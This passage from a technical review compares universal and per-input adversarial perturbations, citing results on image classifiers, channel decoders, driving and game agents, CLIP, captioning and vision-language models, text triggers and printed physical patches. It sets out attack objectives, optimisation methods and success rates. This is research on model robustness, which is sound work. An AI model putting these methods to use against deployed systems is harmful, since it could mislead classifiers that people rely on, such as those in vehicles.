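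But nobody looking at the altered picture would call it a bird. At the perturbation's true strength, the head is barely visible and the truck fills the frame. Even a person who had the head pointed out would still say "truck", because a faint outline counts for very little against a whole vehicle. The network gives the outline too much weight. Jetley and colleagues similarly say of their own directions that the trouble lies more in the network's response to the features than in the features themselves. The recognisable perturbation looks less strange than an unrecognisable one, but the network's answer is just as far from a person's.

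The retraining results make even the improvement in resemblance harder to interpret. If good evidence for "bird" means whatever goes with real birds in photographs, the static is much better evidence than the bird's head, by 74.5% to 23.2%. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) distinguishes attacks that use predictive features from "adversarial bugs", which cause errors without using them. By that distinction, a universal perturbation may be closer to a bug than a single-input one, although it looks more meaningful.

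Usefulness is also an imperfect standard, because a feature that is right on average can still be a poor basis for a particular answer. *Natural Jammers* (2026) identifies unaltered test photographs on which ordinary networks do worse than networks trained to resist attacks, and attributes the difference to non-robust features that mislead the ordinary networks.

Another result from Park and colleagues counts against taking the bird's head at face value. They amplified a universal perturbation for "bird" and tested it on several networks. Ordinary networks labelled more and more pictures "bird" as the pattern got stronger. An adversarially trained network did not react at any strength, nor did it react to the most bird-like patches on their own. It did respond to a universal perturbation that the researchers had computed for it, with five times the norm, so it was not insensitive to all universal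 perturbations.

They take this to mean that non-robust features can be recognisable to people, which is reasonable. But a network with 86.7% accuracy on ordinary pictures, including real birds, did not classify the pattern as a bird even at high contrast. Either the shape is too crude for that network to recognise, or the ordinary networks respond mainly to fine texture that happens to lie where people see the head. The patch test can't distinguish these explanations, since cutting out the head also removes its texture.

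## Universal and single-input attacks compared at equal size

The universal perturbations of 2016 fooled VGG-16 on 78% of ImageNet pictures, while an attack that adapts to each picture can fool it on almost all of them with perturbations of the same size. Part of that difference may come from having to use one pattern for every picture. But the early search method was also crude, and its perturbations were tested on pictures the attacker had never seen, which a single-input attack never has to handle.

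### What has to be equal

In a fair comparison, both attacks use the same model, the same budget in the same norm and the same rule for choosing targets. They also need equal optimisation effort, which is harder to define. PGD with 40 steps on each of 10,000 pictures computes 400,000 gradients. A universal search that makes 40 passes over those pictures in batches of 100 computes the same number but updates its single pattern 4,000 times, while each single-input perturbation gets 40 updates. It is safest to run both attacks until further steps stop helping.

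The universal attack also has to be scored on new inputs. Let $P_{\text{single}}$ be the share of pictures that the best single-input attacks fool, and $P^*$ the share of the base set that the best possible shared perturbation fools. The perturbation that the search actually finds fools a share $P_{\text{base}}$ of the base set and $P_{\text{new}}$ of new pictures. Then

$$P_{\text{single}} - P_{\text{new}} = \underbrace{(P_{\text{single}} - P^*)}_{\text{sharing}} + \underbrace{(P^* - P_{\text{base}})}_{\text{search}} + \underbrace{(P_{\text{base}} - P_{\text{new}})}_{\text{new inputs}}.$$

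Researchers can measure $P_{\text{base}}$ and $P_{\text{new}}$ directly, but not $P^*$, because no one can show that a search has found the best perturbation. Whenever researchers find a shared perturbation that fools more pictures, the possible loss from using one perturbation for every picture shrinks.

### How fooling rates rose after 2016

The survey by Zhang and colleagues collects the fooling rates of successive universal attacks on the same networks. These are historical figures, for networks that are now old:

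| Universal attack | GoogLeNet | VGG-16 | VGG-19 | ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One picture at a time, with DeepFool (2016) | 78.9% | 78.3% | 77.8% | 84.0% |
| A network trained to generate perturbations (2018) | 90.4% | 77.6% | 83.8% | 87.2% |
| Gradient steps on the perturbation itself (2020) | 88.9% | 94.3% | 95.0% | 90.1% |
| Gradient steps with a cosine loss (2021) | 90.5% | 97.4% | 96.4% | 90.2% |

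The small change that the 2016 algorithm finds for one image may do little for the others. According to the survey, Dai and Shu raised the fooling rate by 9% just by choosing a change for each image that pointed in a similar direction to the previous one. The later attacks drop DeepFool and update the perturbation on whole batches. The cosine loss turns the perturbed image's logits away from the clean image's logits, so it needs no correct labels.

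A weak search can make universal attacks look weaker than they are. Wang, Khosravy and colleagues (2026) used an evolutionary algorithm in *Towards Robust Universal Perturbation Attacks*. Such an algorithm keeps and recombines the most successful of many trial patterns and needs no gradients. Their perturbation cut ResNet-50's accuracy from 76.1% to 30.9%, but that of ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, only from 81.1% to 58.2%. They limited the perturbation's size differently, so these figures can't be compared directly with those in the table, and they ran no single-input attack.

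### One pattern for all pictures or one for each

*Comparative Evaluation of Recent Universal Adversarial Perturbations in Image Classification* comes close to a controlled comparison on ImageNet. One attack optimises a single fixed pattern. The other trains a generator, a second network that takes in each picture and produces a perturbation for it. Both trained on 20,000 pictures for five passes, with an L-infinity budget of 10 on the 0-to-255 scale, and the tests used ImageNet's validation pictures. These are the average fooling rates on VGG-16, VGG-19 and ResNet-50 for four of the six losses tried:

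| What the loss rewards | One fixed pattern | A pattern for each picture |
|---|---|---|
| Logits that point away from the clean picture's | 96.11% | 95.59% |
| High cross-entropy on the original label | 94.21% | 98.95% |
| A rival class well ahead of the original one | 88.25% | 97.91% |
| The class the network thought least likely | 87.93% | 87.77% |

When each attack uses its best loss, adapting the pattern to each picture gains less than 3 points. The choice of loss alone changes the fixed pattern's rate by 8 points. Testing only one loss can therefore be misleading, since adapting gains nearly 10 points with the third loss and nothing with the first.

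The generator is not a full single-input attack, because it produces each perturbation in one pass without optimising it on that picture. With the cosine loss, it fooled ResNet-50 on 89.4% of pictures, fewer than the fixed pattern's 94.8%. Running PGD on each picture might therefore do better than the generator. But since no attack can exceed 100%, the fixed pattern is at most 3.9 points behind on average.

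That small gap is partly due to the budget. At a budget of 10, single-input attacks are far stronger than they need to be, and the fooling rate doesn't measure the excess. Even two attacks as far apart as those in Mummadi and colleagues' street-scene experiments could both score above 95% if the budget were large enough for the weaker one.

### Channel decoders

A comparison is more informative when neither attack is close to complete success. *On the Fragility of AI-Based Channel Decoders under Small Channel Perturbations* (Lei, Jalali and colleagues, 2026) provides such a comparison outside image recognition. To protect a digital message from noise, a sender turns each block of bits into a longer codeword and transmits it as a list of +1s and −1s. The channel adds random noise to every number. The decoder must work out which codeword was sent, so it is in effect a classifier with one class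 per codeword.

The attacks targeted two transformer-based decoders. Each attack added a perturbation to the received numbers, within the same L2 budget. The figures below are for the CrossMPT decoder, using a code that turns 24 bits into 49 numbers, on the least noisy channel tested. Each rate comes from a million transmissions.

| Change to the received signal | Share of codewords decoded wrongly |
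|---|---|
| None | 1 in 50,000 |
| Random perturbation | 1 in 9,800 |
| Universal, by gradient search | 1 in 640 |
| Universal, by principal direction | 1 in 340 |
| Single-input, one gradient step | 1 in 170 |
| Single-input, PGD | 1 in 26 |

The better universal attack causes about 29 times as many failures as random noise, but PGD causes about 13 times as many as the universal attack. On the other three codes, PGD causes 6 to 10 times as many. The gap narrows to a factor of 2 to 4 on the noisiest channel, where the decoder already makes many mistakes without an attack.

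Some of the factor of 13 comes from the search. The principal-direction attack takes a shortcut, and it still beat the gradient search, which works on the universal objective itself. The shortcut starts from the gradient $q_i$ of a smoothed loss at each received signal. Moving a distance $\alpha$ in direction $\delta$ raises that loss by at least $\alpha\,\delta^\top q_i - \tfrac{\beta}{2}\alpha^2$, where $\beta$ limits how fast the slope can change. The best $\alpha$ for that signal is $\delta^\top q_i/\beta$, which guarantees a gain of $(\delta^\top q_i)^2/2\beta$. Averaged over the signals, this gain is largest when $\delta$ is the top eigenvector of

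$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} q_i q_i^\top ,$$

the direction in which the gradients are strongest on average. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues did much the same in 2016 when they looked for the direction that boundary normals share most. The derivation lets each signal have its own $\alpha$, including its sign, which a real universal perturbation can't do. Since an approximation of this kind almost halved the number of codewords between failures, the gradient search must have stopped well short of the best shared perturbation, and the shortcut may have too.

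The absolute numbers are somewhat doubtful. The stated limit on the perturbation's length is a thousandth of the received signal's length. Ordinary noise on this channel is about 450 times as long as that limit, so it is hard to see how adding a random perturbation could make failures five times as common. Lei and colleagues also describe the limit as a thousandth of the signal's energy, which would allow a perturbation about 32 times as long. Whichever limit they used, it was the same for every attack, so the ranking of the attacks is more trustworthy than the size of the perturbation.

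They also tested perturbations computed for ECCT, the other transformer decoder, on CrossMPT with a longer code. The single-input perturbations made CrossMPT fail once in 55 codewords, and the universal one once in 880. A standard decoder that involves no learning was also barely affected: its failure rate rose from 1 in 15,000 to 1 in 10,000 under the single-input perturbations and to 1 in 11,000 under the universal one. As in the image experiments of Park and colleagues, single-input perturbations carried over to another network better than universal ones.

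### Experiments in which the shared attack wins

In two recent experiments, one shared perturbation beat perturbations computed separately for each image. Sharing can never strengthen an attack, so the separate perturbations must have been poorly optimised or aimed at the wrong objective.

Zhang, Keung and colleagues (2026), in *UniAda*, attacked networks that take in a camera image and output a steering angle and an acceleration. Two of their attacks weighted the errors in steering and acceleration equally, one with a single perturbation for a whole video and the other with a new one for each frame. On seven simulated videos, with a budget of 2 on the 0-to-255 scale, the average errors were:

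| Driving network | Steering error, one for all frames | Steering error, one per frame | Acceleration error, one for all frames | Acceleration error, one per frame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CILRS | 22.2° | 16.6° | 21.9 km/h | 18.9 km/h |
| CILR | 22.6° | 13.3° | 17.4 km/h | 15.0 km/h |

The per-frame attack on CILRS therefore produced a steering error at least 5.6° smaller than was possible. Zhang and colleagues gave their own method 250 passes over each video and ran the per-frame attack with the settings its designers recommended, so the optimisation effort was probably unequal. They also tested the shared perturbation on the same frames they had used to compute it, 18 to 66 per video. The experiment shows that one pattern can work very well on a short video, but it does not measure how much less effective an attack becomes when it must work on new inputs.

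*CIVA* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) did test its attacks on new episodes. The target was DreamerV3, an agent that receives a series of images of its surroundings, keeps a running summary of them, and uses that summary to choose its actions. Every attack could change each pixel value by up to 24/255. The table gives the share of the agent's reward that each attack removed in two tasks, making a simulated figure walk and playing the video game Pong.

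| Attack | Walking | Pong |
|---|---|---|
| One fixed pattern for every frame | 23.25% | 14.29% |
| Best of four earlier per-frame attacks | 18.79% | 66.67% |
| CIVA, per frame within a shared subspace | 26.07% | 85.71% |

The best earlier per-frame attack differs between the tasks. The one that did well on Pong removed only 1.84% of the reward in walking, less than any other attack, so the per-frame results vary too much to show what a per-frame attacker could achieve. Wang and colleagues argue that the agent's internal summary smooths out perturbations that change between frames. A fixed pattern pushes the summary in the same direction in every frame, which would explain its good result in walking.

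CIVA perturbs each frame separately but builds every perturbation from the same 32 directions. It finds these directions by computing per-frame perturbations in advance and extracting what they have most in common. On the walking task, a per-frame attack on all 12,288 pixel values removed 12.61% of the reward, and restricting the search to the 32 shared directions raised that to 26.07%. With 32 random directions, the figure was 6.90%. A restriction can improve the result only if the unrestricted search was performing badly, and a search with eight steps per frame has little chance of finding good directions by itself. Each figure averages only five episodes, so a difference like that between 23% and 26% may be chance.

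### CLIP, captions and short pieces of text

Several strong universal attacks were reported without a single-input comparison. Huang and colleagues, for example, compared their untargeted perturbations on CLIP only with other universal attacks. They measured success as the share of the model's ordinary accuracy that a perturbation removes. Averaged over eight image datasets and nine encoders not used in the attack, the best earlier method scored 51.6%, a perturbation optimised on one encoder scored 48.4%, and one optimised on 64 scored 75.6%. Much of the apparent limit on universal attacks against CLIP therefore came from computing them on too few encoders. The success rate still varied widely between datasets, from 97.8% on CIFAR-100 to 57.1% on STL-10, another dataset of everyday objects.

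In *CaptionFool*, Parekh (2026) attacked BLIP, a model that writes captions for pictures, to make its captions include a chosen word, such as "pillow". Parekh optimised one pattern on 20 photographs and tested it on 50 from a different collection. BLIP divides each picture into small square tiles. When the pattern covered seven tiles, about 1.2% of the area, it succeeded on an average of 94% of pictures for harmless words. With three tiles it succeeded on 52%. A separate pattern for each picture could therefore raise the success rate by at most 6 percentage points with seven tiles and 48 with three. The attack had no tight limit on how much it could change the pixels inside a tile, so its success is weak evidence about small perturbations.

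Text classifiers showed the same pattern in an older experiment. Wallace and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, looked for short sequences of words that change a model's answer when added to any input. They tested entailment classifiers, which decide whether one sentence follows from another. Adding the same single word to every input cut accuracy on true entailment pairs from 89.94% to 0.55%, so choosing a different word for each pair could have lowered it by at most another 0.55 points. Short triggers also misled sentiment classifiers, and the triggers worked on models that had not been used to find them.

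Text has no pixel budget, and one added word can change what a short sentence means. If that word is "nobody", the classifier may be right to say that the sentence no longer follows. Wallace and colleagues also traced the success of such words to the training data, where the words appear mostly in sentences that contradict the ones they are paired with. The trigger works on nearly every input because the classifier had already learned a shortcut that worked on many training examples.

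### Dividing up the gap

For untargeted attacks on ImageNet, published fooling rates limit how much each of the three causes can contribute to the 2016 shortfall. If a 2021 perturbation fools VGG-16 on 97.4% of pictures, sharing one perturbation across pictures can lower the rate on that network by at most 2.6 points. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that their rates on new pictures were within 2.5 points of those on the base set, so generalising accounts for at most 2.5 points. The rest of the shortfall must come from the search for the perturbation.

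| Network | Pictures the 2016 attack failed to fool | Most that sharing can explain | Least that the search must explain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet | 21.1% | 9.5 points | 9.1 points |
| VGG-16 | 21.7% | 2.6 points | 16.6 points |
| VGG-19 | 22.2% | 3.6 points | 16.1 points |
| ResNet-152 | 16.0% | 9.8 points | 3.7 points |

On the two VGG networks, most of the gap in success rate between universal and single-input attacks was due to weaknesses in the early algorithm for finding universal perturbations. On ResNet-152, newer algorithms have raised the universal success rate much less, so it is still unclear how much of the gap the algorithm explains. Either requiring one perturbation to work on many inputs lowers success more on that network, or the newer algorithms also miss stronger perturbations.

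A universal attack keeps most of its fooling rate on new pictures only when they resemble the base set. *Universal Adversarial Perturbations: A Survey* (2020) reports that attacks computed from real pictures lose more of their fooling rate on a different kind of picture than attacks computed without any. In the survey by Zhang and colleagues, replacing ImageNet photographs with artificial jigsaw patterns lowered the rate of the 2021 attack from 97.4% to 89.5% on VGG-16, and from 90.2% to 65.4% on ResNet-152. The size of the drop also depends on the loss function. In the 2023 comparison, taking the base set from COCO, another collection of photographs, lowered the fixed pattern's rate by half a point with the cosine loss and by almost 11 points with the loss that favours a rival class.

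These limits apply only to a budget of 10 and to attacks that accept any wrong label. The channel decoder results suggest that sharing a perturbation reduces success much more when the budget is tight, with 6 to 13 times fewer failures, although the search also explains part of that factor. The gap could also be larger for targeted attacks. The "sea lion" perturbations on GoogLeNet worked on about 60% of pictures, so sharing could account for up to 40 points. Better searches improved untargeted attacks, which is a reason to expect that they would recover some of those points.

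## How many inputs one perturbation can serve

Mummadi and colleagues' experiments with heaps, groups of images that share one perturbation, showed that the attack weakens as the group grows. Comparing one image with thousands doesn't show how quickly exploitable weaknesses run out at the sizes in between. How much larger a perturbation must be to compensate depends on how similar the images' weaknesses are.

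### The square-root rule

Suppose the network is linear near each of $n$ pictures, so that picture $i$ changes label once the perturbation has moved it a distance $m$ along its own direction $u_i$, a vector of length 1. A shared perturbation $\delta$ must then satisfy

$$\delta \cdot u_i \ge m \quad \text{for } i = 1, \dots, n.$$

If all the directions coincide, one push of length $m$ is enough for any number of pictures. If they are at right angles, a push along one direction does nothing for the other pictures, so $\delta$ must contain a full push for each. By Pythagoras's theorem, its length is

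$$\|m u_1 + \dots + m u_n\|_2 = \sqrt{m^2 + \dots + m^2} = m\sqrt{n}.$$

Real directions probably lie somewhere between these cases. Suppose every pair has the same dot product $c$, between 0 and 1. The smallest perturbation is then an equal mix, $a(u_1 + \dots + u_n)$, which moves each picture by $a(1+(n-1)c)$ along its direction. Setting that distance to $m$ gives a length of

$$m\sqrt{\frac{n}{1+(n-1)c}},$$

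which never exceeds $m/\sqrt{c}$.

| Pictures | Same direction | Dot product of 0.01 | Right angles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $m$ | $m$ | $m$ |
| 100 | $m$ | $7.1m$ | $10m$ |
| 10,000 | $m$ | $9.95m$ | $100m$ |

If every pair of directions has a dot product of 0.01, the perturbation never grows past $10m$, even though the directions are 89.4 degrees apart and would probably seem unrelated to anyone who measured the angle between two of them. The universal perturbations of 2016 were computed from 10,000 pictures and were about 15 to 40 times the single-input size. That is well below the factor of 100 that right angles would require, even allowing for the roughly 15% of pictures the perturbations failed to fool.

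Two pictures that need pushes in exactly opposite directions are a harder case than two that need pushes at right angles, because no perturbation works on both. The toy example with inputs at +1 and −1 is such a case.

The linear approximation also fails once the perturbation is many times longer than $m$. The gradient at the perturbed image may then have little to do with the gradient at the original, so the pushes can undo one another or move an image into some other class. But Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found in 2017 that where the boundary curves around an image, a step at right angles to $u_i$ can also cross it, so a shared perturbation can be shorter than the rule predicts.

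### One perturbation and 160 chosen labels

Fort (2023), in *Multi-attacks*, tested a much harder task than causing the same error on every picture. Fort gave each picture in a batch its own random target label, and a single perturbation had to produce all of those labels. The same perturbation might have to make the classifier label a cat as a tree and a house as a dinosaur.

Fort found the perturbation by gradient descent on the average loss, as in other universal attacks. The network was a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet's 1,000 classes, and the inputs were CIFAR-10 images enlarged to 224 pixels a side.

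After 200 steps, every picture had its chosen label in batches of up to about 160 pictures. In larger batches, more pictures had their chosen labels, but never all of them. In a batch of 1,024, roughly 400 pictures had their chosen labels after 200 steps, and 483 did after 1,000.

The perturbations were large by the usual standard. In Fort's plots of the 200-step runs, the L-infinity norm rises to about 120 on the 0-to-255 scale, where the usual limit is 8. The L2 norm rises to about 7% of the norm of an all-white image, or roughly 6,900 on the same scale. That is over three times the L2 norm of the 2016 universal perturbations and corresponds to a typical change of about 18 per pixel value. The plots cover batches of 96 to 1,024 pictures, so a batch of 160 may need a somewhat smaller perturbation.

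Fort neither limited nor penalised the perturbations' size, so much smaller ones may do the same job. The paper leaves finding the smallest ones to later work. Because there was no limit, the experiment doesn't show how many chosen labels would fit within 8/255. Fort also didn't report single-input attacks in the same setting, so the results can't be used to test the square-root rule. For 160 pictures at right angles, the rule predicts a perturbation 12.6 times the single-input size.

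The choice of pictures could also matter. CIFAR-10 pictures are 32 pixels a side, so the network was classifying blurred enlargements unlike the photographs it had learned from. Fort got very similar results with images of pure noise, which suggests that the attack does not depend on what the pictures show. But sharp ImageNet photographs, which the network classifies correctly and confidently, might still be harder to attack.

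### Counting regions

Fort explains the result with a simple count. Suppose that $N$ regions lie within reach of each picture, each a pocket of pixel space where the network confidently returns some label. A perturbation moves every picture in the batch into one of its own regions. With $C$ classes, the chance that a given picture lands on its chosen label is about $1/C$, and the chance that all $n$ pictures do so is $(1/C)^n$. A search through $N$ candidates should therefore find a success as long as $N(1/C)^n \ge 1$, which gives

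$$n_{\max} \approx \frac{\log N}{\log C}.$$

Fort uses the formula in reverse, to estimate $N$ from the number of pictures attacked. With $n = 160$ and $C = 1{,}000$,

$$N \approx 1{,}000^{160} = 10^{480}.$$

Fort gives only a rough order of magnitude, 10 to a power in the hundreds, and concludes that no one could defend a network by adding all of these neighbouring images to its training set with correct labels.

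The multiplication assumes that the label a perturbation gives one picture is independent of the labels it gives the others. Universal perturbations badly violate this assumption. If one of them gives 10,000 pictures the label "sea lion", the formula returns $10^{30{,}000}$ regions. But the attack works because one pattern pushes most pictures the same way, so its success is not evidence that so many regions exist. The assumption is more reasonable when the target labels are random, since a common push can't produce 160 different labels. Some dependence surely remains, so the figure of $10^{480}$ is best read as an illustration.

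Large batches cause another problem, which Fort acknowledges. When an attack converts 483 of 1,024 pictures, the optimiser may have concentrated on the easiest ones, so the result doesn't show that an arbitrary set of 483 could be converted together. Even if all the pictures are equally easy, converting any of about $10^{306}$ possible sets of 483 would have given the same result, which lowers the implied number of regions from $10^{1{,}449}$ to about $10^{1{,}143}$. The fully converted batches are better evidence because the optimiser could not leave any picture out.

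### What changes the number

If an attack needs many adjustable pixels to work on many inputs at once, a perturbation with fewer pixels should succeed on fewer of them. Fort shrank the images, added a perturbation of the same low resolution, and enlarged the result to 224 pixels a side for the network. Each run lasted 1,000 steps on a batch of 1,024 images.

| Resolution | Adjustable values | Pictures given their chosen label |
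|---|---|---|
| 16 × 16 | 768 | 6 |
| 32 × 32 | 3,072 | 51 |
| 56 × 56 | 9,408 | 148 |
| 112 × 112 | 37,632 | 328 |
| 224 × 224 | 150,528 | 483 |

Fort says the number of images one perturbation can serve grows roughly with the logarithm of the resolution. Going from 16 to 32 pixels a side raises the count more than eightfold, while going from 112 to 224 raises it by less than half, although both changes quadruple the number of adjustable values. At the highest resolution, the number of steps or the supply of easy images may have limited the count.

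The perturbations at low resolution were also much stronger. Some L-infinity norms in the plots reach about 400, but two valid pictures can differ by at most 255, so Fort evidently did not clip the altered pictures to the valid range. Clipping would probably make the low-resolution counts even smaller.

Averaging several networks makes the attack harder, because the perturbation has to suit several networks as well as many pictures. Fort trained ten small networks on CIFAR-10 from different random starting weights, averaged the logits of some or all of them, and attacked batches of 128 pictures for 500 steps. As the group grew to ten networks, the number of successes per batch fell by only about a third, from roughly 95 to roughly 60. With ten classes, chance alone would give about 13.

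Training on random labels makes the attack easier. Fort trained one ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 with the real labels and another with randomly shuffled labels. The attack gave more pictures their chosen labels on the network trained with shuffled labels, and it needed smaller perturbations. This fits the counting account, since a network that memorises arbitrary labels has to switch between classes over short distances and so has more regions near each picture. However, the evidence comes from very large perturbations, with plotted L-infinity norms of up to about 800, three times the pixel range.

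A cleaner test of how demands share a limited number of adjustable values comes from language models. Fort (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations*, changed a model's activations, the lists of numbers into which it converts each token (a word or part of a word). The attack had to make the model continue a text with an exact sequence of randomly chosen tokens. In some runs the same change had to work on $n$ different texts, each with its own chosen continuation. The longest continuation that succeeded half the time followed

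$$t_{\max} = \kappa f\,\frac{a}{n},$$

where $a$ is the number of tokens whose activations the attacker changes, $f$ is the fraction of each list that the attacker may use, and $\kappa$ depends on the model.

For a model with 1.4 billion weights, $\kappa$ was about 119, so changing one token's activations could determine about 119 tokens after a single text, or about 15 after each of eight texts. The total number of tokens stayed roughly constant, so doubling the number of texts had the same effect as halving the number of values the attacker could change.

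This looks quite different from the square-root rule because the rule gives the length a perturbation must have, while the formula gives the number of outputs that a given number of adjustable values can control when their size is unlimited. An attack can run into either limit. Fort tested at most eight texts at once, so the formula may not hold for hundreds.

### Arbitrary labels and one common error

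Giving each picture its own randomly chosen label is harder than causing the same error on all of them. Any perturbation that gives 160 pictures their random labels also makes the network wrong on practically all of them, but a perturbation that makes the network label them all "sea lion" would almost never match the random labels. When the error is the same for every picture, the attacker can also exploit any similarity between the changes that fool the network on each one. Random targets remove most of that advantage, because the changes that push pictures towards different classes are less similar.

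On a linear classifier, many of these assignments would be impossible. Suppose the "cat" score exceeds the "dog" score by 3 on one picture and by 1 on another, and the attacker wants the first classified as a dog and the second still classified as a cat. A perturbation changes the difference between the scores by the same amount on both pictures, so any perturbation that turns the first into a dog also turns the second into one. In a deep network, gradients differ between pictures, which makes the same error harder to cause on all of them but also lets one perturbation affect each picture differently.

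The pictures still have to differ enough for one perturbation to send each to its own target. Fort replaced the batch with 64 copies of one picture, each with different random noise, and gave each copy its own target. With faint noise, the attack failed because the copies were nearly identical. With a noise level of about 0.3, the attack worked as well as it did on 64 different pictures, although noise that strong had already removed nearly all of the network's confidence in the original label.

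*Transform-Dependent Adversarial Attacks* (2024) describes a single perturbation that makes a network return different chosen labels depending on how the picture is scaled, blurred, brightened or compressed. The experiment put up to 25 pairings of a transformation with a label into one perturbation, and the success rate fell as the number grew. Perturbations against a ResNet-50 could hold the most pairings, and those against a large vision transformer the fewest.

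Fort's result is the most direct evidence against the claim that exploits disappear when one perturbation must work on many inputs. With 150,528 pixel values to adjust, a single perturbation could still meet a separate, arbitrary target for each of more than a hundred pictures. The perturbations this produced were well above the usual budget, and may have had to be, which supports Mummadi and colleagues on size.

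A perturbation with 160 unrelated targets is less useful for studying whether perturbations come to resemble their target class, because it has no single class to depict. Park and colleagues saw recognisable shapes appear once about 64 pictures shared a perturbation, but those pictures also shared a target class.

### Fitting a batch and working on new pictures

Success on a fixed batch is not evidence that a perturbation will work on new pictures. Fort chose the 160 labels at random, so no rule connects the pictures to their labels, and there is no correct target for a 161st picture. If someone drew a target for it at random, the existing perturbation would hit it about once in 1,000 tries. The attack has memorised its batch, much as a network can memorise shuffled labels.

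A common error does extend to new pictures, even from a small base set, as the attack by Ye and colleagues showed. *Enhancing Generalization of Universal Adversarial Perturbation through Gradient Aggregation* (2023) reached a fooling rate of about 90% on three ImageNet networks with 500 pictures, and found that adding more eventually stopped helping. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Generalization of Universal Adversarial Perturbation via Dynamic Maximin Optimization*, compared base sets of 500 and 10,000 pictures at a budget of 10/255. These are the fooling rates on 50,000 new pictures:

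| Network | Plain gradient search, 500 | Plain gradient search, 10,000 | Their method, 500 | Their method, 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 89.2% | 96.3% | 96.1% | 97.2% |
| GoogLeNet | 55.4% | 86.1% | 88.1% | 93.3% |
| VGG-16 | 73.1% | 92.8% | 96.8% | 98.4% |
| VGG-19 | 65.5% | 92.9% | 96.6% | 97.8% |
| ResNet-152 | 18.9% | 90.3% | 83.9% | 92.9% |

Before each update to the perturbation, the method makes the 500 base pictures harder to attack. It slightly adjusts the network's weights, and then the pictures, so that the network classifies the pictures more confidently. A perturbation that still works is less likely to depend on details of those pictures.

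The drop from 90.3% to 18.9% on ResNet-152 looks like severe overfitting, but the search may also have been too short. With 20 passes in batches of 125, a base set of 500 gives only 80 updates, compared with 1,600 for 10,000. Either way, the better method shows that 500 pictures contain most of the information an attacker needs. The 98.4% on VGG-16 also means that sharing one perturbation across inputs lowers the success rate there by at most 1.6 points at this budget, rather than 2.6.

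Some attacks fall between causing one common error and assigning arbitrary labels, because they follow a simple rule. In *Double Targeted Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, Benz, Zhang and colleagues (2020) sent one class to one chosen label, such as photocopiers to "castle", and tried to leave the other classes alone. In tests on new pictures with a budget of 15/255 and two ImageNet networks, an average of about 73% of the chosen class received the target label, but so did 14% to 17% of the other pictures.

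Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Router*, asked for several such rules at once. They attacked models that take a picture and a question and write an answer. Their perturbation fills a frame 6 pixels wide around the picture, with no tight limit on how much each pixel in it may change. Pictures of trucks might have to produce one chosen text and pictures of mountains another. They used 50 training pictures per class and tested on new ones. For one of the models, Qwen2.5-VL, the table compares their results with a perturbation that produced the same text every time, assuming equally common classes:

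| Classes, each with its own target | Success on new pictures | Score from one fixed text |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 93% | 50% |
| 3 | 77% | 33% |
| 4 | 61% | 25% |
| 5 | 66% | 20% |
| 9 | 31% | 11% |

Nine targets is far fewer than Fort's 160, but here the perturbation's effect must depend on what a new picture shows. The frame also leaves most of the picture untouched. Li and colleagues attribute the decline to the limited number of pixels. They found that with eight targets, small patches in the four corners, totalling 1,600 pixels instead of 7,056, failed completely on two of the three models. That failure may be partly due to the search, since success was 0% even on the training pictures, while six targets had still given 56% and 75%.

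The proposed explanation of the attack has two steps. The perturbation first moves every picture to a distant region of the model's internal representation, and the remaining differences between pictures then steer them towards different targets. Measurements of the representation support this description, but the linear formula behind it is a poor approximation at realistic sizes. When the underlying picture was strengthened until the attack began to work on Qwen2.5-VL, the formula's error was 85% of the length of the true representation.

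More pixels can also help an attack generalise when it already fits its training pictures. With four targets on another model, LLaVA-1.5, widening the frame from 6 to 8 pixels raised success on new pictures from 64% to 93%, while success on the training pictures slipped from 97% to 94%.

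## Printed patches that must work in any scene

A universal perturbation works only if the attacker can edit the image file, because each value in the pattern must land on the right pixel. A sticker on a road sign reaches the model through a camera, and every photograph shows it at a different size, angle and brightness, against a background the attacker did not choose. But the attacker does not have to hide the sticker's pattern and can make it as strong as the printer allows.

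### The viewpoint dispute of 2017

Earlier researchers had printed altered pictures, photographed them head-on, and found that classifiers still misclassified them. Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017), in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection*, argued that this was little threat to a self-driving car, because a car sees each sign from many distances and angles. They attacked YOLO, an object detector (a network that finds and labels the objects in a scene). They altered 100 pictures of stop signs with each of three methods, printed them on A4 paper and photographed them.

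| Printed stop sign | Detected from 0.5 m | Detected from 1.5 m |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 65% | 28% |
| One large gradient step | 57% | 29% |
| Twenty smaller steps | 29% | 27% |
| Optimisation that also keeps the change small | 34% | 33% |

The twenty-step attack cut detection by more than half at close range but had almost no effect a metre further back. Lu and colleagues concluded that distance destroys the pattern, because a camera with fixed resolution cannot pick up fine detail from far away.

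The evidence is weaker than the paper's title suggests. The detector missed 72% of the unaltered signs at 1.5 metres, so an attack had few detections left to prevent. Coarser patterns could also work better from further away. In a smaller test, Lu and colleagues computed a one-step attack on a separate sign classifier. The detector then found 47% of the altered signs at 0.5 metres but only 7% at 1.5 metres, where it found 30% of the unaltered ones. None of the three methods accounted for distance when computing the pattern. Lu and colleagues asked whether anyone could build an example that works under most viewing conditions, and said that such an example should reveal a lot about how networks represent patterns.

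Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, built some the same month. Their method, expectation over transformation, makes the changes of viewpoint part of the optimisation. If $T$ is a distribution of transformations such as rotation, rescaling and dimming, the attacker looks for the altered picture $x'$ that solves

$$\max_{x'} \; \mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\Big[\log P\big(y_{\text{target}} \mid t(x')\big) - \lambda \, d\big(t(x'), t(x)\big)\Big].$$

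The first term rewards the target label, averaged over the views. The second penalises visible differences from the original, using a colour distance $d$ that roughly matches human perception. Each gradient step draws a fresh batch of transformations, applies them to the same $x'$ and averages the gradients. This is the same method as the universal attack, but with views of one object in place of different photographs.

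The method also works for solid objects. The attacker changes the object's surface colours, and a rendering program produces an image of the object. For a fixed pose, each pixel in the image is a weighted sum of surface colours plus a background term, so the attacker can compute gradients through the renderer with respect to those colours.

| Test on Inception-V3 | Views given the target label |
|---|---|
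| 1,000 flat pictures, simulated views | 96.4% |
| 200 coloured 3D models, simulated views | 83.4% |
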